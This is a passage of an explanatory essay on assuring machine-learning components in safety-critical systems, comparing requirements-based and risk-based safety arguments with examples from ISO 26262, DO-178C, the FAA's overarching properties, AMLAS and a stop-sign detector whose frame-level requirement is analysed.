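# Assuring machine learning in safety-critical systems: arguments from requirements and arguments from risk

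## Safety arguments and what changes when software is learned

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and many standards and regulations require one. An assurance case is broader and can also cover security and other properties. Manufacturers now put components into such systems, such as pedestrian detectors in cars and classifiers of medical scans, whose behaviour comes from data instead of a written program. Engineers have responded in two main ways. Some keep the usual form of argument, which shows that each of the system's stated requirements is right and that the system meets it. Others build the argument around the ways the component can fail, or around a level of risk that society will tolerate.

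Operators of dangerous installations used to claim safety mainly by satisfying the regulator's prescriptions, such as construction codes. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen led the UK offshore industry to formally adopt safety cases, as *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recounts. Operators then had to explain why their installations were safe. Car makers adopted safety cases later, through ISO 26262, the standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. By then vehicle electronics and their supply chains had grown complicated.

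### Hazard, risk and requirement

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an infusion pump delivering a drug too fast. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, bases likelihood on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. A system can therefore be called safe even though it might hurt someone. The guide advises drafters to drop the word "safety" where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

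The car industry uses a close variant, "absence of unreasonable risk". Regulators are less consistent. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) examined what "safety" and "risk" mean in UN, EU, British and German documents on automated vehicles. They found that the meaning is often only implied, and they recommend that regulators define both terms explicitly.

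A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do or what property it must have. Verification checks whether the developers built the system as specified, and validation checks whether they specified the right system. NASA's systems engineering guidance lists four methods of verification: test, analysis, demonstration and inspection. For example, if a requirement calls for a red flag on an arming pin with the words "Remove Before Flight", an inspector can verify it by looking at the pin. Validation tests the product with typical users, under realistic or simulated conditions, to see whether it does what the customer wanted. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. An infusion pump that enforces its specified maximum dose passes every test against its specification, but it can still kill patients if that maximum is wrong.

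### A small safety case in words

Holloway's *Safety Case Notations* works through a short example whose top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. That claim is too vague to test by itself, so the argument includes context: a definition of "acceptably safe", a list of hazards from an earlier analysis, and a limit on how often each class of hazard may occur.

The strategy (the step that breaks the claim into smaller ones) is to give each of the three hazards, H1, H2 and H3, its own sub-claim and evidence.

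- The designers have eliminated H1. The evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has a stated property.
- H2 would be catastrophic, and the limit for catastrophic hazards is a probability of one in a million per year. The evidence is a fault tree analysis, which combines the failure probabilities of individual parts into a probability for the hazard. The result lies below the limit.
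- H3 would be major but not catastrophic, so the limit is looser, one in a thousand per year. A fault tree analysis again gives a figure below it.

This whole argument assumes that the list of hazards is complete. An assumption is a statement the author puts forward without support, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) illustrates the term with almost exactly this case. A critic who can name a fourth credible hazard can defeat the argument without disputing any of its evidence.

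Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a way of drawing such fragments. Researchers at the University of York began developing it in the early 1990s. Claims (called goals) go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, references to evidence (called solutions) in circles, and assumptions in ovals marked with an A. Arrows join them into a hierarchy. The diagram makes the steps of an argument easy to find and challenge. Safety arguments need that scrutiny because they are rarely deductive and, as Holloway notes, establish their conclusions only to some level of confidence. The diagram adds nothing to the logic, since Holloway sets out the same argument in prose, as an outline and as a two-column proof. SCSC also warn that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

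When engineers write the safety argument also affects its quality. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) describe a habit of "wrapping up", in which a team assembles the safety case only after finishing the design and the tests. In their experience, this is widespread in the car industry. Teams that work this way tend to fit the argument to whatever evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the argument alongside the design, from the concept phase onwards, so that they can still change the product if they find a gap in the reasoning.

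### Examples in place of a specification

In conventional software, a programmer writes instructions to carry out a specification. In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most of the components at issue here, developers instead collect examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, such as a camera image with the label "stop sign". *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the training set as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where an unknown function f produced each answer, so that y = f(x). Training adjusts the model's parameters to find a function h that approximates f, by reducing a loss, which measures how far h is from the right answers. A low loss on the training examples proves little, since the model could in effect have memorised them. Developers want the model to generalise,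 meaning to perform well on inputs it was not trained on, so they keep some examples out of training and judge the model on those.

The safety case becomes difficult because nobody writes f down. With conventional code, an assessor can usually trace a requirement to the lines that implement it, but a learned sign detector has no lines about stop signs. A single high-definition colour frame contains over six million numbers, and no engineer could list the combinations that amount to a stop sign half hidden by a branch. The data set serves as the specification instead. If it contains no signs in fog, the specification doesn't cover fog, quite possibly without anyone having decided to leave it out. Testing also changes, because it gives a rate of correct answers on a sample, and somebody then has to argue that the sample resembles conditions on the road.

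Validation also gets harder because people hand tasks to learned components partly when they cannot say exactly what the task is. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) discusses this as the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says, and traces it to unpredictable surroundings, complicated systems and the transfer of decisions from humans to machines. The same paper reports significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, working for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had already set out in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (2019) to sort the kinds of safety argument that engineers can make about such systems from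 the kinds they cannot.

Paterson and colleagues say that the established methods for assuring conventional software "are not applicable to ML components". Their own method, AMLAS, is less radical than that suggests, because it keeps the safety case and starts from ordinary system safety requirements. It replaces the layer beneath, where the argument now has to deal with data, training and the testing of a model. The dispute between the two forms of argument can be framed as how much of the old structure can be kept after this replacement.

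### Two ways to organise the argument

Suppose the control system in Holloway's example protects a pressure vessel. In a requirements-based argument, the main branches are stated requirements: the relief valve shall open above a certain pressure, it shall open within two seconds, and the controller shall raise an alarm if it loses the sensor signal. For each one, the author shows that the requirement is valid, meaning that it specifies the right behaviour, and that the system meets it. If the list is also complete, the top claim follows.

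A safety argument organised by risk might have one main branch for a valve that sticks, another for a sensor that drifts and a third for an operator who overrides the alarm. The author then shows that each is rare enough or does little enough damage. Alternatively, the branches might be tests of whether the remaining risk is low enough, whatever its source.

Both authors could use the same valve tests, but their arguments fail in different ways. A requirements-based argument fails if nobody wrote down something the system needed to do. A risk-based argument fails if nobody thought of a way the system could go wrong, or if the estimate of the remaining risk is inaccurate.

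Arguments from requirements and arguments from risk each use the other's concepts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) drops the phrase "acceptably safe" as too vague and claims instead that the system satisfies all its safety requirements. A side-claim explains that meeting the requirements makes the system safe enough because they are well defined, cover every source from hazard analysis to legislation, and are valid under some accepted criterion of tolerable risk. Risk therefore remains in the argument, but outside its main branch. Holloway's paper defines a safety case as explicit safety requirements, evidence that the system meets them, and an argument linking the two, but its example branches over hazards. The labels describe the main branches of an argument, and the lower branches may use either kind of concept.

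### Three things people call "risk-based"

The phrase "risk-based" causes a good deal of confusion, because engineers and regulators use it for at least three practices.

One approach is to branch the safety argument by source of failure. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* structures the argument around common weaknesses in the specification and performance of learned models. Many of these are functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls that can cause harm even though nothing has broken.

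Another way to structure the argument is by criteria for acceptable risk. Kläs and colleagues proposed such a structure in 2021, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) summarises it. One branch shows that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The other shows that the component meets a numerical target, such as a sufficiently low probability of outputs that could affect safety. Particular failures appear only at lower levels of the argument.

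The phrase also covers the more ordinary practice of putting more effort where failure would be worse. The usual tool is the integrity level, a grade that engineers give to a function or component according to the hazards associated with it. The grade determines how demanding the development process and the evidence have to be. ISO 26262 has four such grades for cars, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. They apply to learned components too. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives perception for autonomous driving as an example of a level D function.

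Scaling of this kind is compatible with either way of organising the argument. NASA's verification process consists entirely of checking products against their specified requirements, but NASA offers its payload risk classes, A to D, as a starting point for deciding how formal the checking should be. Holloway's example has a branch on hazards and a second branch on integrity levels. The second branch claims that the developers built the software to the levels appropriate to the hazards, level 4 for the primary protection system and level 2 for the secondary one, and it cites records of the development process as evidence. So if a company calls its approach risk-based because it assigns integrity levels, that description doesn't show how its safety argument is organised. The levels also need their own argument. SCSC, who use a very similar example, remark that a reader could reasonably ask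 whether anyone has shown that levels 4 and 2 are appropriate to the hazards.

### Why safety belongs to the system in its setting

The same fault in a pedestrian detector can be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in another, even though the model and its test score are identical. For example, a detector might fail to register a person in poor light until the person is 40 metres away. In a campus shuttle travelling at 15 km/h and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this fault does not matter, because the shuttle stops in under two metres. A lorry travelling at 80 km/h with the same braking needs about 49 metres to stop, so it hits the person.

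The risk from a model's errors depends on the rest of the vehicle as much as on its speed. A camera delivers many frames as a car approaches a sign, so software can tolerate a miss in one frame if it combines them, but not if it acts on single frames. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes adding a monitor that detects the learned component's failures and brings the vehicle to a safe state. Such a monitor can lower the risk without changing the model's error rate.

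Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises a road sign correctly but puts it in the wrong position, so that the car responds to a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway and stops abruptly on the main carriageway. They conclude that safety is "inherently context-sensitive", and they distinguish claims about safety from claims about a model's reliability or performance. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition of a safety case, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, already required a system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment".

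Engineers usually describe an automated vehicle's environment with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. This domain is part of the safety case's context, and the safety claims hold only inside it. Developers may be able to describe a warehouse with fixed lighting and a known layout almost completely. Public roads are what Loba and colleagues call an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. According to Paterson and colleagues, researchers are still working out how to show that the description of an operational design domain is complete.

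## The argument from requirements, premise by premise

The classical safety argument for software has four premises:

1. Engineers have found the hazards to which the software can contribute, and the software's requirements cover them.
2. Whenever engineers break a requirement into more detailed ones, the detailed ones keep the intent of the original.
3. The finished software meets every requirement, as tests, reviews or proofs show.
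4. The software does nothing harmful beyond what the requirements call for.

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, draws principles of this kind from the standards of several industries and calls them the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. It adds another, numbered "4+1", that confidence in the premises should match the software's contribution to risk. Integrity levels set how much confidence is required, and the premises stay the same at every level.

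Three standards show how engineers support the premises in practice. DO-178C is the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars, in which Part 6 covers software.

| Premise | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements cover the hazards | A separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems supplies requirements for the software | A hazard analysis yields safety goals for the vehicle | A hazard and risk analysis yields safety functions, each with a required reduction in risk |
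| Refinement keeps the intent | Links in both directions between system requirements, two levels of software requirements, and code | Safety goals, then functional, technical and software requirements, with a check at each step | A check after each phase, from software safety requirements to module design |
| The software meets the requirements | Reviews, analyses and tests derived from the requirements | Inspection, static analysis, formal verification and tests derived from the requirements | Module tests, integration tests and a final validation |
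| Nothing harmful beyond them | Structural coverage, and a safety review of requirements that arose during design | Structural coverage, for confidence that no unintended functionality exists | Structural coverage, and isolation of functions unrelated to safety |

The standards differ in how they set the required level of rigour. DO-178C bases it on the severity of a failure, IEC 61508 on how much risk the function must remove, and ISO 26262 partly on whether a driver could still control the vehicle. ISO 26262 requires a written safety case, while DO-178C lists objectives and leaves the reasoning behind them implicit.

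None of them relies on measuring how often software errs. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the principle behind ISO 26262 is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Developers of learned components, by contrast, routinely measure an error rate but have few agreed practices that count as rigour.

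### Traceability and coverage in six lines

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered Baxter to recall its Colleague infusion pumps, and it traced some of the safety problems in pumps of this type to software defects. Suppose that such a pump has two software requirements. R1 says that it shall never deliver faster than a set limit. R2 says that it shall stop if there is air in the line or the door is open. The code reads:

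```
1  if rate > limit:
2      rate = limit
3  if air_in_line or door_open:
4      rate = 0
5  if service_mode:
6      rate = test_rate
```

Traceability is a recorded two-way link between each requirement and the code that implements it and the tests that check it. R1 is linked to lines 1 and 2, and R2 to lines 3 and 4. An assessor who starts from the requirements can find any that nobody implemented. Starting from the code, the assessor finds that lines 5 and 6 belong to no requirement. Perhaps a technician once used them to calibrate pumps in the factory. If someone leaves a pump in service mode, it will keep pumping with air in the line.

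Structural coverage can also expose this fault. It measures how much of the code runs during the tests that engineers derived from the requirements. Test A sets the rate above the limit, with no air in the line and the door closed. Test B uses a low rate, with air in the line and the door closed. Both tests pass, and together they execute every line except line 6. Statement coverage is therefore five lines out of six, and the engineers must account for line 6. They can delete it, write a requirement for it, or show that it cannot run while a patient is connected.

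A stricter criterion, branch coverage, requires each decision to come out both true and false, which tests A and B achieve for line 3. But if a fault kept `door_open` from ever becoming true, both tests would still pass. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter still. It requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, so the engineers have to add a test with no air and an open door. DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at level D.

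Test coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement, and only the hazard analysis protects against one. If nobody thought of a blocked line, the pump has no code to handle one, and the tests can still reach full coverage.

### "Pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

The hazard analysis changes little when a neural network finds pedestrians in camera images for a car's automatic brakes, because failing to brake for a person is a hazard whatever software does the detecting. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, accept that engineers can state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" completely and trace it up to the hazards. But they find that ISO 26262 misses one kind of hazard because it defines hazards in terms of malfunction. Drivers may overestimate a driving assistant and stop watching the road even when nothing has malfunctioned.

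The argument runs into trouble at refinement, when the next level of requirements should say which images contain a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki try a sufficient condition, that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. Nearly everything that meets this condition is a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair. They also try a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, which rules out lamp posts but not dogs. (The 2017 paper put the limit at nine feet, so even this bound is rough.) Both rules are also hard to apply to an image. Like "pedestrian", the words "leg" and "head" have no definition in pixels, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

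More careful specification will not close this form of the semantic gap. An engineer can write down the requirement that the pump stop when the line is blocked, but nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, even though almost everyone can recognise one.

Partial rules are still useful. In Salay and Czarnecki's terms, a complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows at least one and sometimes several. The height rule fixes the answer for very tall objects and leaves the rest open. Another useful kind of rule is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. If F is the classifier and g shifts the content of an image one pixel to the right, then F(g(x)) = F(x) should hold for every image x. This rule doesn't determine whether the shape beside the bus stop is a person,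 but it covers infinitely many images, which no list of examples can do. Engineers can use it in training, try to prove that the finished network satisfies it, or check it while the car is driving.

Developers rely on examples to define what a machine learning component should do. Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because any training set has gaps. They also reject training as a form of verification because the algorithm fits the model to those same examples.

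They therefore propose a rule for the start of development that if engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they must program it instead of using learning. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" meets this condition, because programmers can implement it with lidar or radar. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that only has to avoid collisions may not need to recognise pedestrians. It does need to if it must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

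### Weights, error rates and hidden functions

An assessor can explain why line 4 of the pump's code exists by pointing to requirement R2. Individual weights in a network can't be explained this way, because training adjusts them together and each one can affect the output for many different images.

The aviation industry raised the same problem in April 2021, when a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, published a statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The committee has members from companies, authorities and universities. The statement is a gap analysis intended, according to SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee later summarised the concerns in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the standard it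 went on to draft. In conventional engineering, people design software that others can explain and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. People cannot directly understand the design of a learned model, and its details do not trace directly to functional needs. The committee would keep the existing standards for whole systems and ordinary software, so the gap it identifies is limited to learned components.

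Testing raises a different problem, because learned detectors typically fail some of their tests. Salay and Czarnecki infer that under ISO 26262 every failed software test is serious, at every integrity level, because engineers accept occasional random hardware failures but can correct any software error on a known input. If developers retrain the detector on the failed cases, those cases are no longer an independent test. The claim that the component meets its requirement therefore has to become a claim about its error rate, and that rate is only an estimate. Salay and colleagues add that even a perfect estimate describes long-run performance, so a vehicle may do worse on the finite number of inputs it meets.

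Structural coverage is much less useful for a neural network. The pump's program skips lines that it does not need, but a typical network runs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image can execute nearly all of its code. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage instead, which counts the neurons that the tests activate. Salay and Czarnecki think that such metrics can achieve the original intent of structural coverage, but that seems too optimistic. Coverage exposed line 6 of the pump's program because the tests came from requirements and line 6 served none of them. No neuron corresponds to a requirement, so tests can activate every neuron without revealing an unintended function.

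A network can also pass a test because of an unintended function. If the images with pedestrians happen to be brighter than the others in the data set, a network that responds to average brightness will do well in testing but fail on a dark street. Salay and Czarnecki count passing a test for the wrong reason as unintended functionality. They want developers to analyse the reason behind each result, which requires an explanation of what the network computed. Some explanation tools learn to produce the reasons a person might give, and they rule these out as a basis for assurance.

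### How much of ISO 26262 survives

In 2017, Salay and his co-authors also tried to measure how many of the software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 still work for machine learning. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to single units of software, and they assessed whether each of these would work on a learned component. Some work unchanged. For example, engineers can inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights. Others need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. About 40 per cent of the 34 do not apply at all, including the rule against using one variable name for two purposes.

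That figure somewhat overstates the problem. The authors point out that the standard favours languages such as C, in which a program is a sequence of commands, and that this bias would also count against established programming styles unrelated to machine learning. They recommend that the standard describe techniques by their intent, for instance by replacing the rule on variable names with a call for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques.

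The 2018 report counts 83 methods and separates two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of an implementation that people can interpret. For each obstacle and each integrity level a, it calculates the share of methods that remain usable:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Suppose that there are three methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and that one of the highly recommended methods drops out. The score is then 3/5, or 0.6. Salay and Czarnecki average the scores over the four integrity levels:

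| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian network has both problems, and the table has no row for that combination. A method that is usable despite both problems must be usable despite each one alone, so the share of usable methods is at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores depend on judgements about which methods apply, and they weight methods by the standard's recommendations, which may not match how many faults each method finds. The contrast between the rows is therefore more informative than the exact values. Engineers can test an opaque component almost as they would any other if they have a good specification, but they lose about half of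 the testing methods if they don't, even when they can read every line of the code.

### Whether the difference is one of degree

A defender of learned components can reply that the argument has never been conclusive for ordinary software either. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, mentions the conventional wisdom that many errors, some would say most, are really errors in the requirements. Tests of ordinary software also cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than half a million years.

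There is also little proof that following a standard makes software safe. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, grant that aviation software has a good safety record, but say little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what "working" means. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, imagined a formal proof that software conforming to a standard is correct, but did not claim that anyone could carry it out.

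The reply is persuasive about specifications. Authorities already approve software whose requirements probably have gaps, so incompleteness alone cannot disqualify a pedestrian detector. The detector's gap is far larger than the pump's, but mostly because of the task. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, describe a neural network that imitates a validated logic table for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The table specifies what the network should do, and the engineers could build their case on formal verification and safeguards during flight.

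The comparison of tests is less convincing. A few tests can be enough for the pump because line 1 of its code shows that all rates above the limit get the same treatment, so one test stands for many others. Nobody can identify such groups from the weights of a large network, and a correct answer on one frame is weaker evidence about the next. The detector is also harder to repair. A programmer can make the pump stop for a blocked tube by adding two lines of code and leaving the rest unchanged, whereas if the detector misses people in wheelchairs, its developers usually add examples and retrain it. Salay and colleagues warn that training can produce a structurally different model even from the same data, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

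The last premise is that the software does nothing harmful beyond its requirements. Here machine learning seems to differ from conventional software in kind, not just in degree. Engineers usually look for unintended functions by matching each part of the software to a purpose, and nobody can yet do this for the weights of a pedestrian detector. Engineers can still limit the harm from outside the network, for example with a programmed component that restricts what the car may do.

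### The overarching properties

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA have studied a version of the argument that does not depend on code. It began with an FAA workshop in December 2015, and Holloway describes the result as three "overarching properties". If a product has all three, it is appropriate to approve it for use on an aircraft.

- Intent: the record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including what the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
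- Correctness: the product does what the record says, under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

These three properties rearrange the four premises. Intent corresponds to covering the hazards, correctness includes both refinement and meeting the requirements, and innocuity is the absence of harmful extras. Daw and Holloway say that the properties are a new expression of old principles, and they find the same three in standards for cars, railways and medical devices. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a wider trend, for novel technologies, towards assurance that sets high-level objectives and leaves open how to demonstrate that they are met. It includes the FAA's work in this trend.

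The wording is less restrictive for learned components than DO-178C. The record need not be a list of requirements, and in one drone case study it was a physical model. A data set could perhaps serve too, but its developers would have to show that it is correct and complete, which again raises the question of whether the examples represent real use. The properties also assume that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want, and applicants only have to state this assumption. For pedestrian detection, it hides the semantic gap.

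Daw and Holloway report a case in which the properties exposed a problem of this sort. A neural network monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they were unsure how representative the data were, but they did establish innocuity. They could do so even though hidden functions in a network are hard to find, because innocuity concerns the impact of extra behaviour, and this monitor was a level D application, the second-lowest of aviation's five grades, where a failure has only minor effects. Assessors of a pedestrian detector that controls the brakes would not have this advantage, because its failures could be serious.

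Critics find the properties too abstract to use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that they need refinement before they can serve as a complete means of compliance. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) says the properties are harder to enforce because they lack a clear checklist, and reports that they were not widely adopted at the time. The working group tried to write evaluation criteria in 2017 and 2018, but case studies revealed deficiencies in them, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to these arguments.

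Daw and Holloway accept that a checklist will not work here. With a mature technology, the applicant and the authority agree on the objectives and negotiate only the activities, but with a new one the applicant also has to propose and defend the objectives. They regard the abstraction as a strength, and it has proved useful for locating gaps, though it helps less with filling them. Holloway also concedes that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient.

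NASA researchers have since begun to list what the evidence might be. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) want developers to show that a learned component contributes correctly to a validated intent and does not contribute to failures of the aircraft. They still list traceability, but only "where applicable". They do not say how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality.

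## Safety requirements for a learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, adapts the argument from requirements to components that have no hand-written program. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and supplies an argument pattern for each. Each pattern is a fragment of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for the details of a particular component. The method is mainly for supervised learning in which training ends before the product goes into use, though a variant called AMLAS-RL covers reinforcement learning.

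### Six stages and their claims

| Stage | Main claim | Main support | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, component and environment, plus the arguments from all later stages | Safety requirements that do not mention machine learning |
| 2. Requirements | The ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | Expert review, or simulation of a system that obeys them | Thresholds for the model and the conditions in which they apply |
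| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | A justification of the data requirements, and checks of the data against them | Separate sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | The model meets its requirements on the internal test data, and its developers used a suitable approach | Test results and a log of design decisions | One selected model |
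| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not seen | Independent tests and, where feasible, mathematical proofs | A model with known limits |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies the allocated requirements inside the real system | Tests on the target hardware and arrangements for monitoring | Findings from use, which can reopen earlier stages |

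The scoping claim, at the top of the argument, explicitly assumes that the system's engineers have identified the right safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS therefore doesn't cover the first premise of the classical argument, that the requirements cover the hazards, and the safety case for the whole system has to support it separately. The second premise, about refinement, becomes the claim that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements allocated to the component. The third, that the finished software meets its requirements, is supported by testing in the last three stages.

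None of the six patterns has a branch for the fourth premise, that the software does nothing harmful beyond its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues do tell developers to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and to write further requirements against any hazardous behaviour, but this only helps with behaviour that somebody has noticed.

Developers often return to an earlier stage because of results from a later one. If internal tests show that the model does badly in bright sunlight, for example, they may need to collect more sunny images. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose users found a new hazard after deployment. The system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so its developers revised the original hazard analysis.

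The early stages of AMLAS can be the hardest. The team that applied it to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, struggled most with scoping and requirements. Clinicians, safety engineers and machine learning developers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was before they could say what the model must avoid.

### Performance, robustness and data

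AMLAS requires at least two kinds of ML safety requirement. A performance requirement sets a threshold for a measurable quantity, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting people in a defined area. A robustness requirement states the conditions in which the model must reach that threshold, such as a range of lighting or any pose of the person.

Such measures lose information about safety if they treat all errors alike. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph matters more for safety than misreading it as 30 mph, but an ordinary accuracy score counts the two errors equally. They also warn that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce a system that passes its tests but still behaves in unintended ways.

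The data sets then become part of the specification. This idea is not confined to York: *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) lists "data as requirements" alongside natural language, user stories and formal methods. Salay and Czarnecki's objection was that a training set always has gaps. AMLAS answers it in part by placing written requirements above the data and making developers check the data against them. Those data requirements cover four properties:

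- Relevance means that the data match the intended use. X-ray images for a system in British hospitals should come from the types of machine used there.
- Completeness means that the data cover the conditions named in the robustness requirements.
- Accuracy mostly concerns labels. In one study of retinal images, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors, in relative terms, after the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.
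- Balance concerns how often each class or feature appears. DeepMind developed a model to predict acute kidney failure with data that came overwhelmingly from men (93.6 per cent), although the model was meant for both sexes.

A separate team assembles the verification set, hides it from the developers, and looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. The set therefore contains a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary driving or clinical work would produce. It is good for finding weaknesses, but the model's error rate on it is not an estimate of the error rate in use.

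### From missed signs to a requirement on frames

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, has a similar lifecycle. Engineers define the range of inputs and the AI safety requirements, design the system, manage the data sets, then verify and validate the result, building the assurance argument as they go. Each refined requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as an allocated safety requirement, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the system meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, the developers must report this to the engineers of the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 still governs hardware faults and conventional software errors.

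Hawkins (2025) works through this lifecycle for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, the UK's national standards body. Paterson and colleagues use nearly the same example to explain AMLAS.

The derivation starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest engineers could set this limit by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Neither work gives a figure, so suppose the limit is one and the car passes 500 stop signs in that distance. The permitted probability of missing any one sign is then 1/500, or 0.002.

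Because the car can combine many frames of each sign, the system's architect works out from the frame rate and the design of the decision software how many detections it needs per sign. The car's top speed and its braking in poor conditions determine how far away it must recognise the sign. Hawkins arrives at this requirement:

- **SR1:** the component shall detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

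Neither work shows how the 95 per cent was calculated from the permitted misses. This matters because SR1 is measured in frames and the original limit in signs.

### What 95 per cent of frames buys

Suppose that the detector misses exactly 5 per cent of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about one in ten trillion. The car would almost never miss a sign altogether. If the errors are fully correlated, the detector recognises a given sign either in every frame or in none. It then never sees one sign in twenty, and it still satisfies SR1.

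The table compares four detectors that all miss 5 per cent of frames, assuming 500 signs and the same number of frames for each.

| How the errors are distributed | Signs never detected |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the first 4 metres of every 80-metre approach at constant speed | 0 |
| Errors are independent from frame to frame | Practically 0 |
| The detector never recognises 2 per cent of signs, and misses about 3 per cent of the frames of the others | 10 |
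| The detector never recognises 5 per cent of signs, and recognises the others in every frame | 25 |

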